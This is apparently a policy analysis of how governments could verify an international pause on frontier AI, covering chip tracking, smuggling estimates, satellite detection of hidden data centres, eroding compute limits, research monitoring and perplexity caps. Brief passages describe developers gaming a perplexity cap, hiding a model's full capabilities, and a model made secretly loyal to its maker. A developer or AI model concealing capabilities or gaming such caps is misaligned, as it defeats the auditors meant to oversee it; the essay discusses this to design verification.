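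If states signed an agreement tomorrow, inspectors would have to rely mostly on site visits, cameras, power meters and keeping machines switched off. Compliance would probably be hardest to verify in the first year or two, unless governments were willing to leave many of their chips idle until better tools were ready.

### Keeping new chips inside the system

Supervising known chips achieves little if new ones go to unmonitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. MIRI's researchers suggest cameras and spot checks in the factories, with inspectors counting components at each stage and checking that defective parts are destroyed. In Plan A, American and Chinese auditors carry out these checks together, and manufacturers may sell only to licensed customers.

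This is feasible because very few companies can make the parts:

- TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors. It also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory.
- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only three producers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the very fast memory that AI chips need, at least in Koopmanschap and Barten's account.

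Inspectors would therefore have to watch a handful of factories, and if tracking failed, governments could halt production altogether. At present, a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complicated to build unnoticed. Secret factories could become a realistic worry if much simpler chips were enough to violate the agreement, but such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

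China is the main exception to this concentration. Huawei designs AI chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can fabricate them, and China has begun to make its own high-bandwidth memory. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centres, expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Memory is the main bottleneck. Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

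Even a few percent of Nvidia's output is still significant for a secret project. Nvidia's chips make up most of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, so 1% of Nvidia's share would be around 100,000, enough for ten sites of 10,000. If China were a party to the agreement, inspectors would be stationed in its factories as they would be in TSMC's, and would have only a few more buildings to monitor. China's domestic industry would matter much more if China expelled the inspectors. The United States and its allies could cut off foreign chips, machines and memory, but Chinese factories could go on producing.

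### What smuggling shows

American export controls are the closest thing to a test of whether governments can control where AI chips go. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all AI compute in China.

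Epoch AI used two methods to make this estimate. The first added up the public allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled the result up for unreported smuggling. The scaling up is largely guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggled compute is publicly reported, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This method gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each handles, and gave about 700,000.

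Two earlier estimates are in the same range. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst for the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI used much of the think tank's method for estimating the grey market. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

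Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang had never acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

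Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites listed equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. But a treaty inspector would look for this sort of discrepancy, which was found by comparing import records with a count of the equipment on site.

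The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, raised another problem, which is remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Chinese developers reportedly use advanced American chips remotely, in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. American rules generally permit this, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures do not include it. An agreement would have to cover it, since a training run is equally dangerous whether the developer owns the chips or rents them from abroad. Inspectors would need access wherever large numbers of chips are located, so the countries that host them would have to take part.

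The smuggling figures are a poor guide to how many chips would be diverted under an agreement, because a pause signed by China would change the conditions behind them. Reselling controlled chips is now legal in China, the Chinese government has no obligation to help enforce American law, and no system tracks each chip after its sale. Many of the smuggled chips may also be in ordinary data centres that Chinese inspectors, or foreign ones with China's permission, could enter. The greater worry is that any agreement would begin with several hundred thousand H100-equivalents whose location the American government doesn't know, and the uncertainty in that estimate is larger than the number of chips a secret project might need.

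### Finding hidden sites

If new chips can no longer be diverted, inspectors need to find only those that existed when the agreement began. Epoch AI has already used publicly available permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites that hold about 15% of the world's AI chips, though it was looking only for the largest sites. Without access to the site, it has also estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes imagery as an independent source of evidence to use alongside other tools, which it cannot replace.

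Large data centres are much easier to identify from above than small ones because their cooling equipment is distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and must remove the same amount of heat. It fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings of that size have cooling towers or large water-cooled plants. Smaller sites use the same kinds of cooling equipment as ordinary businesses.

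The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on how visible each site is when nobody is trying to hide it, and a rough calculation of how long each site would take to reach two proposed limits on training. MIRI's draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while two of the other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. The calculation assumes that each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed at the precision commonly used for training.

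| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visibility from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Easy to see | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly visible, because the cooling plant is unusual for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from a hospital, hotel or supermarket | 4 weeks | 80 years |
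| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive features | 10 months | 800 years |

Satellites would handle most of the monitoring under the looser limit, because a site too small for them to detect would also be too slow to break the rule. That isn't true of MIRI's limit, which even a site with 100 H100-equivalents could exceed within a year. MIRI's draft would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold several hundred times smaller than what satellites reliably detect. Inspectors would have to depend on sales records, declarations and informants for clusters of that size. A looser limit is easier to verify but permits more dangerous training, and this tradeoff gets worse as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

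Electricity records could narrow the search if utilities cooperate. Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. The estimate for those above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power. Power data are most useful when combined with imagery, because a building that looks normal may still use an unusual amount of electricity.

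The people who build, supply and run a secret data centre might also reveal it, particularly if the agreement protects and rewards whistleblowers. Small sites are again harder to detect, because they employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. MIRI's researchers also propose keeping track of the leading AI scientists, who number perhaps in the hundreds, reasoning that a secret project would need some of them.

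### How firm the 10-megawatt figure is

The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW rests on one small study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to distinguish data centres from other buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses do not locate a boundary very precisely, and the sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might or might not have caught a 5 MW site. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than any in the open literature. Engineering provides independent support for the figure. The most conspicuous cooling equipment makes economic sense only above about 5 to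 10 MW, so detection would probably become harder around that size regardless of the classifier's results.

The figure may also overstate how well inspectors could find data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report results for data centres that the program missed, but not how often it mistook other buildings for data centres. In a search of an entire country, even a low rate of false alarms could send inspectors to thousands of ordinary warehouses. Satellites also detect heat and machinery, not computing power. A 10 MW site has the computing power of 10,000 H100s if it uses H100s, but newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, so a site just under the detection limit will contain more computing power every year.

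The biggest uncertainty is deliberate concealment. Clymer's sample consisted of known data centres, so it is weak evidence about sites that a well-funded government wanted to hide on territory it controls. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out actively concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider 100,000 difficult but not impossible to conceal, and describe the whole range as very uncertain. Inspectors could be reasonably confident that nobody had hidden a data centre comparable in size to today's largest, but much less confident about one a tenth or a hundredth of that size.

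### How many chips would escape

A different approach is to subtract the chips with a known owner from the total that manufacturers sold. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's data. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Google 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total.

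Epoch AI estimated who owns the chips and did not trace individual ones. Its *Methodology* explains that it started from the revenue of Nvidia and other suppliers, divided it among the big buyers using analysts' estimates and company statements, and put the remainder under "Other". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also stresses that it tracks ownership and not use, and it does not cover location. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, and Epoch AI counts these as the property of the cloud companies.

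Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips to Chinese owners as a group, and the other 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies, including known ones such as Tesla, and owners nobody has identified. Smuggled chips are probably in that second group, because Epoch AI did not add them to its Chinese total until the end of April 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving something like a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is very rough. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that a mistake in subtracting Oracle's chips had made the "Other" category too large by about a million H100-equivalents, which is as much as the entire quantity Koopmanschap and Barten leave unexplained.

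In Plan A, the AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips by using customer records and because the largest data centres are easy to spot. A member of MIRI's technical governance team guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would be missed, but stressed that nobody knows.

| Estimate | Chips that escape | Total from which they escape | What it assumes |
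|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million H100-equivalents (5%) | 20.2 million worldwide | Public information, before any inspections |
| Plan A | 1.5%, or about 500,000 in the scenario's secret Chinese project | China's chips when the deal begins in 2029 | Declarations, sales records and inspections, with China hiding as much as it can |
| MIRI researcher's guess | 10,000 to 500,000 (0.05% to 2.5%) | About 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025 | A full verification effort, including a search for ordinary chips that someone has adapted for AI |

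The three estimates are closer when expressed as percentages, and most of the difference comes from what each one measures. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure is based on what outsiders can infer today from company accounts, so it should shrink once governments open their records and let inspectors in. The other two estimate what would remain after that. Only MIRI's guess includes chips not made for AI. Plan A leaves consumer devices alone because they are much weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper phone or laptop cannot contain one.

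No inspection has tested any of these estimates, and Plan A's seems optimistic given how little anyone knows about the chips smuggled so far. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips is above the top of MIRI's range, and those chips made up about 3% of the world's compute at the time. To reach 98.5%, investigators would have to find most of them as well as nearly all the others. That might be easy with China's full cooperation, but Plan A is supposed to work even if China cheats as much as it can.

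The same percentages also represent more chips each year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips alone were equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of the total that Koopmanschap and Barten used. If the world's stock has grown as fast as sales, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Losing track of 1.5% would have meant about 300,000 H100-equivalents a year ago and would mean about 750,000 now. The Plan A scenario assumes a stock of roughly 200 million at the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that would be about 3 million worldwide.

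The number of hidden chips should begin to fall after an agreement takes effect. Chips wear out, and a secret project could not replace them if inspectors had closed off the supply of new ones. Investigators would also keep looking, with more records and informants than they had at the start. MIRI's researchers count on both effects but know of no good estimate of how long AI chips last in use, so a hidden stock could dwindle in a few years or remain usable for most of a long pause.

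## Limits on research and falling compute thresholds

A secret project's chips may wear out during a long pause, but the project may also need fewer of them each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A compute limit that is low enough to prevent the training of dangerous models when governments sign an agreement may therefore be too high a few years later, even if everyone obeys it.

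### The proposed limits

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, four give numbers. The four are MIRI's draft, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Some also limit how fast a facility may compute. The table converts those limits into numbers of H100 chips, assuming each chip runs at its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

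| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 100 H100-equivalents, ban above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 1,000 H100-equivalents, ban above about 100,000 |

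MIRI's limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The loosest limits would allow a training run 250 times larger. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They would also cap post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, at 10²³ FLOP.

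The proposal by Miotti and colleagues limits both computing speed and total training compute, and the speed limit makes it stricter than its training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be alone. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a developer who obeyed the speed limit could not get near the training limit in any practical length of time.

### How quickly a limit loses its force

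Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new algorithm as the computation the old algorithm needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the computation the new one needs. If researchers achieve a gain of g every year, the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years.

If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given task falls tenfold in 2.1 years. A task that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents when an agreement begins would need only 10,000 about two years later, and a site with that many is close to the smallest that satellites reliably find. After another two years the task would need 1,000, which fit in a site that looks like a supermarket from outside.

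The usual estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets this figure from the falling price of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with an Epoch AI estimate and a guess by Dario Amodei, and all three imply that the computation needed halves every six to eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores instead and gets a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no progress to fiftyfold. Its estimate for the models with the most efficient algorithms is ninefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions against putting much trust in the specific numbers.

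| Yearly gain | Time for 100,000 H100-equivalents to become 10,000 | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP to become 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 9× | 1 year | 3.1 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The last row comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each capability level, the essay tracks the model that had reached that level with the least training compute, then averages the trends using subjective weights. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60× was too high for catch-up progress but 3× was too low.

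Catch-up is faster partly because a follower can train on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. A secret project could use distillation to copy today's best models but not to surpass them, because it would have no stronger model to learn from. The high estimates therefore matter most if existing models are already dangerous in the wrong hands. For superintelligence, three- to sixfold a year seems a better guide. At that rate, inspectors would have between 15 months and two years before the size of the site needed shrank by a factor of ten.

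These are averages, and progress can come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older network design to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A limit could look safe for years and then fail within months of a single discovery. A method other than deep learning might need far less computation from the start, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would probably fail if such a method were developed.

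*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also finds that many of the gains from better algorithms appear only in large training runs. In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that better hardware would have brought over the same period. Home computers may therefore become dangerous more slowly than the average rate of algorithmic progress suggests, which would help inspectors. But a run of that size is a hundred million times smaller than MIRI's limit, and the gains have been much greater at the scales that the proposed limits cover.

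A freeze on the size of training runs would still slow AI considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in computation for the largest runs at about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, that is equivalent to a fifteenfold increase in computation each year. If governments stopped the growth in computation and nothing else changed, the threefold gain would remain, which is about 40% of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency improved sixfold a year instead, progress would continue at about half the earlier pace.

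Governments could respond by lowering the limits every year, but they couldn't do so for long. If MIRI's 16-chip threshold had to fall by two-thirds each year, it would reach a single chip after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research mainly for this reason.

### Whether research needs many chips

A 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests that much research on new algorithms needs very little hardware, so inspectors could not control all of it by controlling chips. Barnett looked at the algorithmic innovations behind two frontier models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power their inventors had used. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that around half of the innovations took less than eight H100-equivalents. According to a post by a MIRI researcher,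 about two-thirds took less than 16, so chip controls alone would prevent only about a third of such innovations.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the innovations in the study were not equally valuable. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and Scher cites industry practitioners who say they need bigger tests to learn which ideas are worth pursuing. Sixteen H100-equivalents would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. A small group limited to that hardware could come up with many ideas without finding out which of them work at the frontier.

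MIRI's draft would require anyone training above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips to submit the code, which inspectors, or more likely their software, would check against a list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The check would stop a project from developing a new method on a few hidden chips and then testing it on a large legal cluster, but not a project with enough hidden chips to run the test itself. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could do a 10²⁴ FLOP test in three days.

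### Watching the researchers

Scher's paper is the most detailed attempt so far to explain how governments could check on research directly. It covers how inspectors could detect forbidden research but does not settle which research an agreement should forbid. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or small groups who continue for ideological reasons. The paper lists 28 mechanisms, five of which prevent or discourage research rather than verify that it has stopped.

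| What the mechanisms target | Number | Examples | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Research leaves few physical traces |
| Declared companies and researchers | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitored work devices, review before publication | They cover only people whom inspectors already know about |
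| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training methods and data, screening of what models produce | They miss hidden chips, and several need years of development |
| The spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Securing model weights, algorithms and data | A determined state could probably steal them |

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. Governments could set up both quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

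For declared companies, Scher favours software that reads all the code and reports only suspected violations, so inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the software reviewed the right code every time and that nobody had tricked it. They would also need a clear rule. If an agreement forbade all new training, they could look for any workload that resembled training, but a narrower rule would require them to judge what a piece of code is for.

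The paper ranks the mechanisms by informally weighing their costs and benefits, so it is a better guide to what governments should develop than to what would work. Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify research limits, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Some of the mechanisms could also do harm, because a government that monitors researchers' devices and reviews their papers could use the same powers against its critics.

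Research limits might work fairly well even with imperfect detection, because most people and companies obey the law. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, even a cut to 10% would extend the 2.1 years in the earlier example to 21. The slowdown would probably be smaller, since a state that cheated could choose its best people and give them plenty of chips, but such a law would clearly make a limit on training last much longer.

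### When AI does the research

Governments could most easily enforce research limits if progress depended on a small number of people. The same researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and guesses that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped. Two governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. At a third of the current rate, a threefold yearly gain would become a gain of about 1.4 times, and the number of chips required would take more than six years to fall tenfold.

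The researcher calls these numbers gut estimates and assumed that people were still doing the research, but AI is doing more of it. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate doesn't measure how much of the progress came from Claude.

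Still, the figure can show roughly how MIRI's guess would change. If AI could carry on 26% of the research without the 500, and the other 74% slowed to a third of its former pace, progress would continue at about half its old rate. The tenfold fall would then take about four years instead of six. The AI might achieve much less if its supervisors were among the 500. But Claude's share rose so much in six months that any plan built around a list of names could be out of date before governments had negotiated it.

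AI systems that do research would also be harder to find than human researchers. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy it, and a small enough model runs on ordinary computers. At present a secret project needs both experts and chips, so investigators can look for either. Once AI can do all the research, they will have only the chips to look for. However, according to Scher, constant surveillance of an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than constant surveillance of a person.

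Inspectors could use that freedom to screen everything that models on declared chips read and write, or to allow those chips to run only approved models. AI companies already screen their models' conversations for other forbidden uses. However, users might disguise their research. Scher also points out that copy protection on films and software, the closest precedent for restricting what a chip may run, has a poor record. MIRI hoped to avoid such controls by stopping early, but if Anthropic's estimate is even roughly right, an agreement made now would need them from the start.

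### Whether to publish the research

Governments would also have to decide how to handle any research they still permit. Plan A proposes that all of it be done in the open. Anyone could read the training code and repeat the experiments, though nobody could download the model weights. If one government disliked what it saw, it could propose a ban.

An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence supports this from experience. Its author works at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier models and recently questioned the leading American developers about theirs. METR had to justify each question by linking it to a specific risk, and could not simply ask the companies how they train their models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the material. If research were open, outsiders could notice dangers that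 nobody had thought to ask about, and a company's competitors, who have the most relevant expertise, could point out a breach as it happened. Openness would also make it much harder to build a model secretly loyal to its maker.

The opposite view is that openness would give every discovery to the people an agreement is meant to stop. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread fears that someone will publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. This participant would restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. The United States has long kept nuclear weapon designs and some radar research secret. But Scher observes that an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge and hard to protect. Scher expects secrecy to delay a hidden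 project at first but not to give lasting assurance.

Openness seems better suited to Plan A than to a full halt. Under Plan A, companies keep building stronger models, so governments constantly need to judge whether the next step is safe, and many independent readers would help. Under MIRI's draft, there would be much less research to judge, and a published breakthrough could permanently undermine the agreement. The essay accepts that openness would destroy very valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China, and predicts that governments will settle for outside auditors with more limited access.

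### Capping what a model can predict

A limit on computation weakens because it applies to what goes into a model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposed limits based on the finished model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss. Lower values mean better predictions.

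OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on a level of perplexity, along with other measurements, that nobody would go below until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for going lower was a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning, the current practice. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for laboratories to agree on such limits and require safeguards before each further step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

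A limit on a model's perplexity would apply however few chips the model took to train, so a developer could not evade it with a more efficient algorithm. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to a limit on compute, since better efficiency appears to account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

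*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate but about five months at the newer one. If better algorithms explain much of the change, the estimates of threefold yearly progress are too low, because they rest mostly on older models.

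On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but says that a limit based on it would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a cap on pretraining would therefore give laboratories an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. To show how much loss can miss, Lorica compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the difference came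 from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is serious if post-training alone could turn today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider this plausible in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, and think such a researcher could most likely build smarter systems without breaking the cap. They also show how a developer could cheat, using the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to reveal its full capabilities.

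Comparing models from different laboratories is a smaller problem. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is therefore easier to predict, which makes Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are. An auditor could correct for this by testing every model on the same text and measuring its prediction error per character.

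Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the cap as a first standard that developers could strengthen later, preferably with limits on research so that unused algorithms did not accumulate while it was in force. As part of an international agreement, the cap could bind companies that let auditors test their models. A secret project would not submit its model for testing, so governments would still have to find its chips or its people.

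## What a secret project does to the value of a ban

If governments fail to find a secret project, it may build the dangerous system first while everyone else waits. It may also take less care than an open developer would, and keep what it learns about safety to itself. A false suspicion can do damage too, because a government that wrongly believes a rival has a secret project may start cheating in response. Searching for hidden chips helps against a real project, but correcting a false suspicion requires evidence that the rival is innocent, which is harder to produce.

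### How fast a hidden project could move

In one branch of the Plan A scenario, China runs a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than Epoch AI's central estimate for chips already smuggled into the country. The AI Futures Project assumes that roughly half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research before the deal, so the secret project would have about 0.5% as much compute as that research used.

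A secret project's pace would fall by less than its compute, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so a laboratory with four times the chips moves only twice as fast. The square root of 0.005 is about 0.07, so a project with 0.5% of its former compute would move at about 7% of its old pace and take about 14 years to make a year's worth of progress.

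This is close to the scenario's own dates. A reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread noted that an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence in 2031, a year after the pause takes full effect, yet the secret project seems to need until about 2044. The reader asked why one year of work should take more than ten. A co-author of the scenario replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project would have very little. The square-root rule gives fourteen years from 2030, which is also 2044, though the match may be partly luck. Astral Codex Ten also reports the scenario's estimate as more than a decade.

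The number of hidden chips is uncertain. The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that such an effort could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of earlier research compute | Pace under the square-root rule | Time to make one year of earlier progress |
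|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (0.1% of the world's total) | 0.2% | 4.5% | 22 years |
| 500,000 (the scenario's figure) | 0.5% | 7% | 14 years |
| 2.8 million (1.4% of the world's total) | 2.8% | 17% | 6 years |

The square-root rule matters even more than the number of chips, and Gan assumed it without estimating it. The project with 500,000 chips would need 200 years if progress were proportional to compute, but less than four years if progress rose only with the fourth root of compute.

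Comparing the secret project with the whole world may also make it look slower than it would be. The 100 million research chips belong to competing companies that repeat much of each other's work, while the secret project is a single team. One of Plan A's authors has said that the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If that means each laboratory separately, the project would move at 18% of a laboratory's pace and need five and a half years to do what the laboratory did in one.

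The hidden chips might not last that long. A participant in the thread thought most AI chips break after about five years of use. In five years, a project moving at 7% of the old pace would make the progress that used to take about four months, and one moving at 18% would make about eleven months' worth. Whether the project could finish before its chips failed would depend on which comparison is right.

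### What leaked algorithms would change

These estimates assume that the project does all its own research. If it could also use everyone else's, and training efficiency kept tripling each year, its 500,000 chips could do the work of 1.5 million after one year and of 100 million after a little less than five. If limits on research cut the yearly gain to about 1.4 times, reaching the equivalent of 100 million would take around 15 years.

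A real project would get only some of this benefit. According to a footnote to the Plan A scenario, new network designs and training methods are easy to pass on, but large libraries of training tasks and software built around particular hardware are not. Some algorithms also work well only at a scale that a hidden project could not reach.

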